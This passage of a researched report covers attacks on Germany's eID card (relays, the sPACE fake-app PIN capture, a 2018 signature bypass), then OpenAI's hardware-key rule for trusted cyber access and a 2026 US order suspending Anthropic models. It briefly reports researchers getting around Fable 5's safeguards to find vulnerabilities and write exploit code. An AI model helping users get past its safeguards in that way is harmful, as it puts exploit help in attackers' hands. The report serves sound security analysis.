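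An optional pad still helps somewhat, because a keylogger can't record a PIN that the holder types only there. But Morgner and Oepen mention other ways to learn a PIN, including phishing, watching people in public places and guessing popular choices such as 123456. An attacker who knows the PIN can ignore an optional pad. If the pad were compulsory, someone would have to type the PIN at the reader for every login, so a remote attacker would need more than the PIN.

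They proposed a filter in the reader that would block every attempt to prove the holder's identity to the card except through the reader's own pad. They judged this to be the only complete protection against relays that worked with existing hardware and kept all the card's functions. It could not help people with basic readers, which had no pad. Those people could only keep the card away from the reader or have the online function switched off.

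Officials had taken up the idea by the end of 2010 but had not specified how the filter should work. BSI set out detailed rules in its *Common Criteria Protection Profile Standard Reader* (2013), a list of security requirements that laboratories can test products against. A standard reader must refuse a PIN that comes from the host. It must also prevent the host from running PACE through the reader or changing the PIN. If the host supplies the number printed on the card, the reader must ask the holder for confirmation.

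The episode illustrates that a certified component protects only the steps that have to pass through it. Even if someone tested every key and circuit of the 2010 PIN pad and found no fault, an attacker could still bypass it.

The 2013 requirements make the holder enter the PIN on the reader's pad, but other steps are still outside the tested device's control. For example, the host tells the reader which data the holder has agreed to release, and the reader must forward this to the card unaltered. A standard reader needs an indicator light but no display, so the holder relies on the computer's screen to know what they are approving. BSI also excluded the host's driver software from the evaluation, and assumed that users are trustworthy and check the reader for tampering before each use.

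In 2010, users had no good way to tell whether a reader was genuine. The eID client showed whether the connected reader was certified, but Morgner and Oepen found that it only compared the reader's name with a list. Depending on the operating system, the name came from the driver or from the reader itself, and an attacker could potentially control either. A counterfeit comfort reader would receive both the PIN and access to the card. Genuine comfort readers contained a certificate that could have distinguished them from counterfeits, but only the card checked it, and only when making a signature. Nobody could revoke a compromised reader's certificate either, because the card had no access to revocation lists.

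### From readers to phones

Many people now use their phone as the card reader and run the eID client on it as an app. The press kit for AusweisApp, the German government's client, describes logging in with a smartphone as "particularly easy".

Use of the online function has grown quickly from a low level. Surveys by Initiative D21, a German non-profit, found that the share of cardholders who had ever used it was 9% in 2021, 10% in 2022 and 14% in 2023 (Initiative D21, *eID*, 2023). Initiative D21 (2024) reported 22%, with another 17% who had the function ready but had never used it. In February 2026, a speaker in the Bundestag's digital committee said that, according to the organisation's latest survey, about a quarter of Germans use it (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026).

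Many people still can't use the function. *Digital Identity in Practice* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2025) reports an October 2024 survey in which 35% of adults had activated it. New cards come with the function switched on, but holders have to replace the provisional PIN before they can log in.

Phones probably contributed to the increase by removing the need to buy a reader, but these surveys do not separate phone logins from reader logins. People also needed a reason to use the card. The speaker in the Bundestag attributed the increase partly to more third parties accepting it, for instance to open accounts or activate phone contracts. Initiative D21's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Digitalen Identitätengesetzes* likewise blames low use on a lack of applications and other hurdles, not on technical defects.

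Estonia made the change later and more deliberately. Its cards have had a contactless interface since late 2018, but four years later Estonia still did not use it for logging in or signing, because its legal position and security were unclear. The state information authority commissioned an analysis, and in 2024 it added NFC to its mobile signing app, RIA DigiDoc. ID.ee's *The use of NFC in RIA DigiDoc is gaining momentum* (2026) reports that the use of physical readers has since "declined significantly", but gives no number. The authority plans to phase out support for readers in this app. It also announced that from autumn 2026, websites could let people log in by holding a card against their phone.

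According to the Bundestag, the German government next plans to put a digital ID derived from the card on the phone, as part of a digital wallet due to launch on 2 January 2027.

### One device for everything

*Analysis of the Possibility to Use ID1 Card's NFC Interface for Authentication* (Kalu, Kamenik and colleagues, 2022), the study commissioned by the Estonian authority, describes how a phone login could work. The website sends a request to an app, which asks the user to hold the card against the phone and enter a four-digit PIN. The app then opens an encrypted channel to the card with PACE, using the number printed on the card, and sends the PIN and the request through it. The card signs the request, and the app returns the signature to the website.

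The app thus receives the PIN, displays the instructions and communicates with the card. Under the German classification, this is a basic reader with the host built in. A filter like the one Morgner and Oepen proposed would not help, because there is no separate pad on which it could force the PIN to be entered.

There is still a good case that a phone is safer than the computer and basic reader it replaces. Phone operating systems isolate apps from each other much more strictly than a typical home computer did in 2010, so an ordinary malicious app can't simply record what someone types in another app. The holder also has to hold the card against the phone, which makes it harder to leave the card there by accident. A card left on a desktop reader was one of the conditions for Morgner and Oepen's attack. Most people were never going to buy a €150 comfort reader, so their realistic alternatives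 to a phone were a basic reader or a password.

The case against using a phone as the card reader is that an attacker only has to compromise its operating system to read the PIN, change what the screen shows and use the card while it is against the phone. With an enforced PIN pad, an attacker who controlled the computer would still have to get the holder to type the PIN on another device. Isolation between apps also doesn't protect a user who installs a malicious app and types the PIN into it. Kalu and colleagues included malicious and fake apps among the threats they examined, and criminals already use such apps to get people to tap their payment cards on their own phones.

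The change has probably made the average user safer, because a phone is better protected than a home computer with a basic reader, and few people owned a better reader. Someone whose identity is valuable enough for an attacker to spend months compromising their phone would be safer with a comfort reader that requires the PIN to be entered on its own keypad and shows the request on its own display. This is only an option while the software still supports such readers.

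## Interception by software on the user's own device

When someone logs in with an identity card and a phone, a single app, the eID client, connects the holder, the card and the service. BSI says it coordinates the whole process on the user's side. The client connects to an identity server, which determines which service the card communicates with. The client shows the holder that service's name and, unless the holder has a reader with its own keypad, also receives the PIN.

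A malicious client can't extract the chip's secret key or read the encrypted data. But as in a relay attack, the attacker only needs the card to respond to a login that the attacker started.

The attacker can get the user to install a fake client, or tamper with a genuine one. One form of tampering is hooking, altering a running program to read or change its data. In both cases the user may see the usual screens, and the service can't use the card's protocols to detect that the client is fake or altered.

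Genuine clients can also have flaws. A day after the first official client became available, Jan Schejbal, a member of Germany's Pirate Party, showed that attackers could use its update function to put malicious programs on a PC. According to W&V's *Sicherheitslücke bei AusweisApp*, BSI said it would check the result and supply a new version if it found a weakness.

### The sPACE finding

In February 2024 an anonymous researcher known as CtrlAlt published an analysis of a vulnerability in logging in with the German ID card on a phone. CtrlAlt called it sPACE, for "spoofing PACE", after the protocol that checks the PIN. The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2024-23674.

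CtrlAlt used the official app's open-source code to build an app that recorded the six-digit PIN as the user typed it, and demonstrated the attack on their own data. "I was surprised at how easy it was to compromise the system," CtrlAlt told Der Spiegel. Biometric Update's *White hat hacker reveals vulnerability in Germany's digital ID* reports that an attacker could intercept logins to government services, health platforms and banks. About ten million people were using the online function at the time.

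The attack works only if the victim runs a fake or altered client. The catalogue entry, reproduced in Enginsight's *CVE-2024-23674*, gives the example of someone tricked into installing a fake version of an official app. A person who types the PIN only into a genuine, unaltered app is not exposed to the attack. The card behaved exactly as its specification requires, and CtrlAlt did not break PACE or copy a chip.

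The attack is possible partly because the user enters the PIN on the same device that communicates with the card, so a single malicious app can access both factors.

The service also can't identify the software at the other end. The identity server checks the card thoroughly but doesn't check the client, so correct answers from a genuine chip don't show which program passed them on.

The catalogue entry also mentions the eid:// links that websites use to open the client. No one owns such a link scheme, and any malicious app could claim it, according to *EUDI Link Governance*, a design document for the digital wallet published by Germany's interior ministry (BMI). A login link therefore might not open the genuine app, even if it is installed on the phone.

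The US National Vulnerability Database rates the problem 9.6 out of 10 (critical), while BSI told Der Spiegel that it saw no reason to change its risk assessment. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the score reflects how much damage a successful attack would do and how technically difficult it is. It also accounts for the victim having to do something, but not for how many people would install a fake app.

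### Whose obligation is a secure phone?

CtrlAlt had told BSI about the vulnerability in December 2023. BSI acknowledged it but replied that this was "not an attack on the eID system", only on users' devices. The catalogue entry records BSI's position that a secure environment on the client side is "an obligation of the ID card owner". CtrlAlt objected that this places too much responsibility on users. According to the technology website Basic Tutorials, the researcher thought BSI's advice was of little use because users can't prevent such attacks.

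The law supports BSI's position, since the identity card act directs holders to use the online function only in an environment that is secure by the state of the art. BSI's technical argument is also reasonable. No login method that runs on a phone, including banking apps, is safe from someone who fully controls the phone. If every compromised phone counted as a flaw in the identity system, no system would pass, and people might go back to passwords, which are easier to steal.

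But the attack does not require full control of the phone. According to Biometric Update, the malicious software could be either a sophisticated Trojan with access to the entire device, of the kind some governments use against dissidents and journalists, or a fraudulent app that the user downloads from an app store. In the second case, the user types the PIN into the wrong app, but the phone may be up to date and working as its maker intended, with every app properly isolated from the others. Calling that device insecure is a stretch, and BSI's distinction between the eID system and the user's device fits this case badly, because the system's designers decided that an app should take the PIN.

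Official advice does help against fake apps. The AusweisApp download page recommends installing the app from the operating system's app store or from the page itself. Someone who does this, and never types the PIN anywhere else, avoids most fakes. CtrlAlt's claim that users can't prevent the attack is therefore too strong in general, but it is right about the Trojan and about a fraudulent app that gets past the store's checks.

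BSI distinguishes full clients, which work on their own, from eID kernels, which have no screens and which developers build into other apps. A bank's or insurer's app may therefore have a legitimate reason to ask for the PIN. Telling users to use only AusweisApp would be simpler, but it would wrongly exclude such apps. Users have to judge whether each app is legitimate, with little to go on except its name and its place in the store.

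BSI's *Hash values for AusweisApp* lists digital fingerprints of the Windows versions, which users can use to verify a downloaded file. For macOS, iOS and Android, it refers to the app stores, which BSI says ensure the software's integrity. BSI therefore gives phone users no better means of checking, and in practice the holder's obligation on a phone is to trust Apple or Google.

The official publicity doesn't make the obligation very clear either. A June 2026 press kit for AusweisApp tells users that nobody can intercept or view their card data, and that they can see who receives the data in every transaction. Both statements fairly describe the genuine app, but a fake one can show the holder whatever the attacker wants. *Digitale Identitäten nutzen* (2025), a set of webinar answers from Governikus, which develops the app, says that only someone with both the card and the PIN can identify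 themselves. CtrlAlt's finding, like the earlier relay experiments, fits this claim only if access to a card through someone else's phone counts as having it.

Basic Tutorials reports that CtrlAlt did not know how to close the gap and advised people to use secure apps, much as BSI does. CtrlAlt could still be right about who should carry the risk. The holder can avoid some fake apps but can't detect a good Trojan. BSI and the ministry can change how the client receives a PIN and how websites open the client. A service can decide that a card login is not enough for a very valuable transaction. A legal obligation on the holder may settle who pays after a fraud, but it gives the service no evidence about who is logging in, which is the purpose of the card login.

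### No recorded attacks, and few relevant changes

There is no public record of anyone exploiting sPACE against a real victim. BSI told Der Spiegel that it had no evidence of specific attacks. sPACE is not on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. podatnoscpl's *CVE-2024-23674* (2024), an entry in a Polish database that includes updates to April 2026, gives a 0.1% estimated probability of exploitation.

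This is moderately reassuring, because a large campaign with fake apps would probably have produced complaints and news reports. A few attacks on selected people might not have, since the service's records would show a genuine card and a correct PIN, and the victim might learn of the login only when a bill or letter arrived.

The official app has changed in small ways since the disclosure. Governikus' *AusweisApp Release Notes Release 2.2.0* covers the first versions afterwards, from 29 February and 10 April 2024, and lists no change to how links open the app. Governikus' *AusweisApp Release Notes 2.5.5* covers later changes up to 14 August 2026. In September 2024 the developers stopped the app from displaying external content in its own windows. In January 2026 they turned on the phone's screenshot protection during PIN entry. In April they disabled web browsers' access to one of the developer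 interfaces by default, and in August they prevented outsiders from inserting code into an error page the app generates.

None of these entries mentions the eid:// scheme or any check that would let a service recognise the genuine app. Release notes are summaries, so the developers may have changed something without listing it. More importantly, improvements to the genuine AusweisApp, such as screenshot protection, do not protect someone who types their PIN into a copy of the app.

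An older change helps people who log in on a computer and use a phone as the card reader. Since July 2023, the app's default has been for them to enter the PIN on the phone, which keeps it off the computer, much as a reader with a keypad would. They can also set the phone to show again what data the service is requesting. This protects against a malicious program on the computer but not against a fake app on the phone, because the phone is still a general-purpose device that handles both the PIN and the card.

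A better method for links is for a website to open the app through an ordinary web address. The phone then checks with that address that its owner has approved the app. In its design document, BMI prefers this method for the wallet because the owner of a web domain can prove ownership, which nobody can do for a custom scheme. BMI also warns that if someone forgets to renew the domain's security configuration, the redirection fails for every member state. Domain links would make it harder for a fake app to take over a login that begins on a real website, but they would not help a user whom the attacker has persuaded to open the fake app directly.

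BSI has not lowered its assessment of the system. In March 2025 it published *German eID LoA Mapping*, which is meant to prove that the card meets all requirements for "high", the top trust level under European rules.

### When the service's own software is at fault

An earlier flaw let an impostor log in as someone else without touching that person's device. The security company SEC Consult described it in November 2018 in an advisory, *Signature Bypass / Authentication Bypass in Governikus Autent SDK*, and in a longer blog post, *My Name Is Johann Wolfgang Von Goethe*. Wolfgang Ettlinger of SEC Consult used the flaw to log in to a demonstration website as the poet Goethe.

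The chip's encrypted channel ends at the identity server, which then sends the result to the website. In the variant SEC Consult examined, the result passes through the user's own device, so the server signs it to prevent the user from altering the name or date of birth. The website verifies the signature with a software library and then reads the data. Many websites probably used the Autent SDK, a library from Governikus.

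A website using the Autent SDK could verify a correctly signed result and then read a different, altered one. This broke the assumption that a website reads the same data whose signature it has just verified. The signature, the card and the client were all sound.

An attacker needed one result with a valid signature. It could concern anyone, and it could be old, because the website read the expiry date from the altered data. It could also come from a different website, because several public bodies, including the German pension fund, shared one identity server, and a result signed for one of them would be valid at the others. The simplest way for attackers to get a signed result was to log in with their own card, although this left their details in the website's log.

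Websites that recognised returning customers by the card's pseudonym were safe from the attack at login, because an attacker could not guess another person's pseudonym. An attacker could still open a new account in someone else's name. The flaw therefore affected identity proofing more than later logins, which is the more serious problem for a service that checks identity only once. Some websites would have rejected the attack because of how they handled the incoming data.

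SEC Consult reported the flaw to BSI's emergency response team in July 2018, and Governikus released a corrected library in August and informed affected customers. After publication, Governikus said that the attack was not possible with real applications. SEC Consult replied that it had first found the flaw while testing a client's internet-accessible website, and had reproduced it on the demonstration site to simplify communication with Governikus and the public. SEC Consult had never said that every website with the library was vulnerable. On this evidence, at least one real application was vulnerable, and nobody has published a count of the others.

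The 2018 attack did not require the victim to install anything, type a PIN or own a card reader, so cardholders could not have prevented it by being careful. The few parties who could help were easy to identify. Governikus corrected one library, its customers installed the update, and anyone checking for past attacks could search the logs for the traces that SEC Consult described. The client-side sPACE attack is harder to carry out on a large scale, since each victim has to run the wrong app, but it is also much harder to end, because there is no single piece of software to correct and no obvious trace for a service to search for.

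### Would attestation help?

Services could ask the client for an attestation, a signed statement by hardware or its maker about what a device is or where a key was made. Apple and Google both give developers functions that extend attestation to apps. The app requests a signed statement from the phone that the app is a particular developer's, is unaltered, and is running on a phone that passes certain security checks. The service verifies the signature before it accepts the login.

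This would let the service tell which software is at the other end. A fake client would lack the statement, so the identity server could refuse to continue. The German system already certifies clients, but certification can't do this. BSI's *Zertifikat nach Technischen Richtlinien des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (2026) confirms that a laboratory tested version 2.5.0 of AusweisApp against the guideline for eID clients. The certificate doesn't verify the copy on a given person's phone, and it is never sent to the identity server.

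No one appears to have tested attestation against sPACE, so its benefit has to be inferred. It would probably make fake apps much less useful, provided that the attestation is tied to the same login and covers the app that takes the PIN. It would not stop a fake app from collecting the PIN, since an app can do that without contacting the service. It also would not reliably detect a Trojan that controls the operating system, because attestation relies on the phone to report its own state accurately. AusweisApp also runs on Windows and macOS, so if services demanded attestation only from phones, attackers could pose as computer users.

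Attestation would disadvantage people who use other software. The German system has always allowed more than one client. According to a company announcement on PresseBox, BSI certified the Open eCard App in 2015 as the world's first open-source eID client. A list of approved apps could include Open eCard, but attestation would still exclude anyone who compiles the program from source or modifies it, and perhaps anyone whose phone runs an operating system that Google has not approved. The official download page also offers the Android app as a direct download, and a check that required installation from the app store would exclude people who install it directly.

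Making the official app closed-source would achieve little. CtrlAlt saved some work by using the published code, but a fake app only has to look like the real one and follow a protocol whose specification is public. Closing the source would also stop outside researchers from inspecting the real app.

Someone would also have to maintain the list of approved apps, covering every app that contains an eID kernel and keeping up with new versions. After releasing version 2.5.0, Governikus numbered five more between April and August 2026. Apple and Google, which issue the statements, would hold much of the power to exclude people, which is awkward because the system's designers deliberately left out a central login provider.

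For most logins, such as checking a pension record, excluding careful users of unusual software seems unjustified, because nobody is known to have carried out the attack it would guard against. It may be justified where a false identity could do great harm. The obvious people to exempt would be those who use a comfort reader, which is safer than any phone, but a service cannot do this at present because the identity server receives no proof of which reader the user entered the PIN on.

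## How hardware tokens are used to restrict access to AI models

Individuals who want OpenAI's models to refuse fewer requests about computer security must show a government ID and register a physical security key. The key must supply a signed statement of which model of key it is. A German identity server, by contrast, receives no information about which card reader the ID holder used.

OpenAI uses the ID to establish who owns an account and the key to keep everyone else out of it. An eID card can do both, but a security key can't identify anyone. Identification became urgent in June 2026, when the US government ordered another AI company, Anthropic, to exclude foreign nationals from its newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals.

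### Trusted Access for Cyber

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that loosens cybersecurity restrictions on its models for people whose identity it has checked. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code can read the same whether the user wants to repair the code or attack it. Restrictions meant to stop attackers had therefore also obstructed legitimate security work.

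In April OpenAI began extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as know your customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a provider's customers are. But OpenAI still reviews every request, so rejected applicants may not see much difference from a central decision. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it, according to its troubleshooting page.

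OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access tiers differ. With default access, GPT‑5.5 refused to write code demonstrating a published vulnerability, but it wrote the code for a verified user. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber would also try the code against a live target. OpenAI said the Cyber version was meant to be more permissive than GPT‑5.5, not much more capable. For most models, the programme therefore controls how much the model refuses, and people without special approval can still use the model with its standard safeguards.

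OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's current overview lists which models each tier covers.

| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna, GPT‑6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
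| GPT‑6.2 Astra, GPT‑6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few may have Red as an exception. An individual who has passed the ID check and registered a key therefore gets fewer refusals on the models in the first row, but none of the newer ones.

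In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to open advanced security work with Astra to a group of testers first and to Blue members later. In December, Blue members still got Astra with its standard safeguards unless they belonged to an organisation with Red approval.

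The physical-key rule thus protects the lower of the two tiers. OpenAI reserves its most permissive models for organisations, which follow different rules.

### From passkeys to physical keys

OpenAI introduced Advanced Account Security on 30 April as an optional setting for ChatGPT accounts. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes it as protection for people at increased risk of attack, such as journalists, elected officials and political dissidents. The announcement also made it compulsory from 1 June for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber who used the most permissive models. These members could still comply by using software passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a phone or in a password manager.

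OpenAI then began requiring a hardware-backed passkey, whose private key stays inside a physical device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gives the starting date as 1 September and reports that members who didn't comply would return to standard access. The rule covers only people who apply as individuals, and OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October. Yubico (2026), which makes YubiKeys and sells them to OpenAI's users at a discount, overstated the rule's reach when it announced on 1 September that the requirement was live for "all" members. The rule was still in force in December.

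A verified account is worth stealing because a thief can use it to get help that their own account would be refused. Banks give customers security devices under the same threat model, in which the adversary is an outsider and the account holder is the victim. An account holder who cooperates with the outsider is a separate problem, which OpenAI addresses mainly through terms that prohibit sharing or selling access.

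### Enrolment

OpenAI's instructions require applicants to secure their accounts before the identity check. Applicants need a paid plan and must register at least two secure sign-in methods, one of which must work across devices. At least one must be a physical key that meets FIDO2, the common standard for such keys. The other can be a passkey on a phone. Applicants then save a set of recovery keys, and OpenAI signs the account out everywhere, so the next login must use one of the new methods.

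The applicant can verify their identity only after that. According to Biometric Update, the verification company Persona checks a government ID and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. Finally, the applicant selects which registered key to use for Daybreak. An applicant who completes every step may still not be approved.

According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, a security key must be a model with current FIDO2 certification, and its private key must be impossible to export. A passkey on a phone or computer does not qualify. OpenAI verifies the key's model by attestation, a signed statement that the key provides at registration. The browser may ask the user for permission to pass this statement on. Two TrustKey models are currently ineligible.

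The statement concerns only the security key. OpenAI learns nothing from it about the computer into which the user plugs the key.

Unlike an identity card, a security key is sold in ordinary shops, which don't need to know the buyer's name. Its owner may have used it for years before applying to OpenAI. Only OpenAI's records link the key to the person, by associating both with the same account.

### How a security key signs in

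When the user registers a security key, it generates a new pair of cryptographic keys for that service alone. It sends the public key to OpenAI and keeps the private key. At a later login, OpenAI's server sends a fresh random challenge *c*. The browser combines the challenge with the web address that requested the login, known as the origin, and passes a hash of the result, a short digital fingerprint, to the security key. The user touches the key, which returns a signature. Slightly simplified, this is

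σ = Sign(SK, H(domain) ‖ flags ‖ counter ‖ H(c ‖ origin))

SK is the private key for this service and H is the hash function. The domain is the one the user registered the key for. The flags record that someone touched the device and, if the service requested it, that they entered a PIN or used a fingerprint. The counter can help a service detect a copied key, although some devices leave it at zero.

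The server verifies the signature with the public key it stored at registration. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the origin is its own address. A recorded answer therefore cannot be reused at the next login, as with the German identity card.

A security key has a different key pair for every service, so two websites can't compare their records to learn that they share a customer. The German card instead prevents this with a key shared by a whole generation of cards.

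Origin binding ties a login signature to the web address that requested it, so a fake site cannot reuse it. For example, an attacker might send an OpenAI user a link to a convincing copy of the login page at a slightly different address. If the account used a password and a code sent by text message, the user might type both into the fake page, and the attacker could enter them on the real one within seconds. A security key prevents this because the browser won't let the fake page request a signature for OpenAI's domain, and the key has no key pair for the attacker's domain. Even if the attacker obtained a signature, it would contain the wrong origin and OpenAI's server would reject it.

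A security key cannot read the web page, so it depends on the browser to report the site's address correctly, much as the German chip depends on the eID client. The browser has an advantage over the eID client because it loaded the page itself and therefore has the page's address. An article published by the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind the standard, simplifies this process by describing the passkey itself as checking that the site is the real one.

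A valid signature shows OpenAI that the security key enrolled earlier is taking part in this login and that someone touched it, but it doesn't contain the user's name. A passport chip, by contrast, stores the holder's name and nationality in a file signed by the issuing state, and Germany issues its national identity card only to German citizens. To learn a user's nationality, OpenAI would have to look at the earlier ID check, because logins with the key don't reveal it.

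### Signing in and recovering an account

According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, users of this feature can no longer log in with a password or a code sent by email or text message, and they receive an email when someone logs in. Sessions are also shorter, although OpenAI gives no figure. Session length matters because OpenAI checks the key only at login and then relies on the browser or app the user signed in with.

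Members have to choose a physical key for Daybreak, but they may also keep other passkeys on the account, including synced ones, and sign in with those. OpenAI's instructions do not specify whether members must use the physical key at the start of every Daybreak session. If they don't have to, the rule ensures that each member owns a physical key, but not that the key was present when somebody used the model.

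A user who loses a security key can sign in with another registered method. Someone who has lost every method needs a single-use recovery key. The account then stays locked for another 48 hours, presumably to give the real owner time to react if someone else has found the recovery key. Support staff can't shorten the wait, reset a password or add a new sign-in method. This prevents an impostor from talking them into handing over the account, but a user who loses every key may lose the account for good.

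German cardholders can reset a forgotten PIN in person at an office. OpenAI has no such office, so account recovery relies on a secret that the user has stored. OpenAI says that starting a recovery does not in itself end trusted access, although the account must still meet the security requirements. But members who lose their approval by switching off Advanced Account Security or removing their last qualifying key have to repeat the identity verification, and may not be approved again. This seems sensible, because OpenAI can't know who used the account while the protection was off.

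### What organisations do instead

OpenAI does not offer Advanced Account Security for enterprise-managed accounts or for accounts whose email domain an organisation has claimed. Members of a ChatGPT Business workspace who have individual Daybreak access are still subject to the rule, even though some may be unable to turn the setting on.

One member described the result in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. They had been using trusted access since April through a work address that was not eligible for the setting, and support staff suggested a personal address. The member opened a new account and completed Persona's check, but OpenAI's site displayed a message that their identity could not be verified or that the account was ineligible. This is a single unconfirmed complaint, but it illustrates that OpenAI grants trust to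 an account, so an approved person can't simply transfer that approval to a new one.

When OpenAI announced the June rule, it let organisations attest instead that their single sign-on, the system through which employees log in to all their work services, used phishing-resistant authentication. "Attest" here means that the organisation gives its word, without a cryptographic signature from any hardware.

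OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the current rules. Persona may verify the business, and OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is suitable. Organisations with Red approval must require staff to log in through single sign-on. The guide does not repeat the condition about phishing, which may still apply. Single sign-on by itself doesn't guarantee that staff use a physical key, since an employer could let them log in with a password and a code.

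Many organisations also connect their own software directly to a model. The software identifies itself with an API key, which is a string of text, so nobody has to touch a device. For GPT‑6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts such connections only from network addresses that the organisation has registered. A thief who copied the API key would also need to send requests through the organisation's network.

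OpenAI requires a physical key from a freelance researcher on the lower tier, while a company with access to GPT‑6 Cyber may not need one. OpenAI has other ways to hold a company to account. Under its *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, an organisation guarantees that its application is accurate, may give access only to its own staff and is responsible for everything done with its credentials. If someone uses those credentials in breach of the terms, the organisation must also compensate OpenAI for third-party claims, and the usual limits on the organisation's liability do not apply. An established company has a strong incentive to avoid that liability. However, the contract can't stop an intruder who has got into the company's login system, and OpenAI depends on the company to notice and report the intrusion.

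### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent the order.

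Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. It did so because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Location would have been a poor substitute for nationality, since the order covered foreigners living in the United States. Even if every customer had owned a physical security key, the keys could only have assured Anthropic that each account was still in the hands of the person who enrolled it. To know whether that person was American, Anthropic would have needed to record nationality at enrolment, from a document that shows it, for a product that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

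The dispute behind the order was about the model's behaviour. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the method exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities. It still trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often.

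On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, and users around the world regained access on 1 July. Most of this information comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the safeguards as strong and the order as a misunderstanding. By its account, the company never worked out how to identify foreign nationals. Instead, it changed what the model would do for any user, and the government then withdrew the restriction on who could use it.

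The order may still influence how companies prepare for the next one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers need to evaluate whether to have internal controls on users' nationality. This is advice about legal risk and does not mean that any law requires such controls.

### Anthropic's identity checks

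Anthropic had already begun checking some users' identities. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reports that the company announced its work with Persona in April and updated its privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the order. Some people speculated that the checks were connected to the order, and suggested that Anthropic could now satisfy the government by admitting only users who proved US citizenship. An Anthropic engineer replied that the update applied to a small subset of users and had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos.

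The dates support the engineer. Gizmodo also points out that such an ID check would often not establish citizenship. Driver's licences in most states do not show citizenship, and foreigners living in the country on a visa can get them.

Under Anthropic's current policy, *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks and other safety and compliance measures. They need a phone with a camera and an original government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driver's licence or national identity card. Persona may also ask for a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots, or digital and mobile IDs.

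A German user could therefore present an identity card, but the instructions call only for a camera and do not mention the chip, so Persona would judge the card by how it looks. Persona can compare a selfie with the photograph printed on the card, which is a clear advantage over an online eID login, where only the PIN links the card to its holder. But a photograph of a document is much easier to fake than a chip's answer to a fresh challenge.

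People also object to giving these companies their documents at all. According to Gizmodo, Persona faced criticism earlier in the year after researchers found it checking users' biometric data against government watchlists, and the chat service Discord then dropped a plan to use Persona. Anthropic responds to such concerns by limiting what Persona may do with the data. Persona stores the ID and selfie images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Neither company may use them for marketing or to train models.

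### State eID as a possible gate

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published requirements include logging in with a national eID card or a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials. Anthropic's refusal of digital IDs would, as written, exclude Germany's planned wallet. Greenberg Traurig's advice and the speculation Gizmodo reports, which both followed the June order, concerned checking nationality. Neither included a proposal to use state eID, which would be only one way to do that.

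Requiring an electronic ID card would let a service check cryptographically that a genuine document was taking part, and repeat the check at a later login for a particularly sensitive model. The service could also ask for less information. A photo of an identity card shows everything printed on it, while an online login with the German card can release single items, so a company that only needed a user's age or citizenship would not have to receive a home address.

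The practical difficulties are large, especially for a rule like the June order. The United States has no national identity card, so the citizens whom the order allowed to continue could not have proved their status with one. Passports show nationality, but not every American has one. For users elsewhere, an AI company would have to support many national systems, each with its own rules. Germany, for example, requires an authorisation certificate.

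A company could avoid some of this by using the eID card once, at enrolment, and a security key for every login afterwards. It would then have a state-certified name or nationality and a login that resists phishing. But the state would have certified only the person who enrolled, and anyone who picked up the key could produce the later signatures by touching it.

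## Which eID weaknesses carry over to security keys for AI accounts

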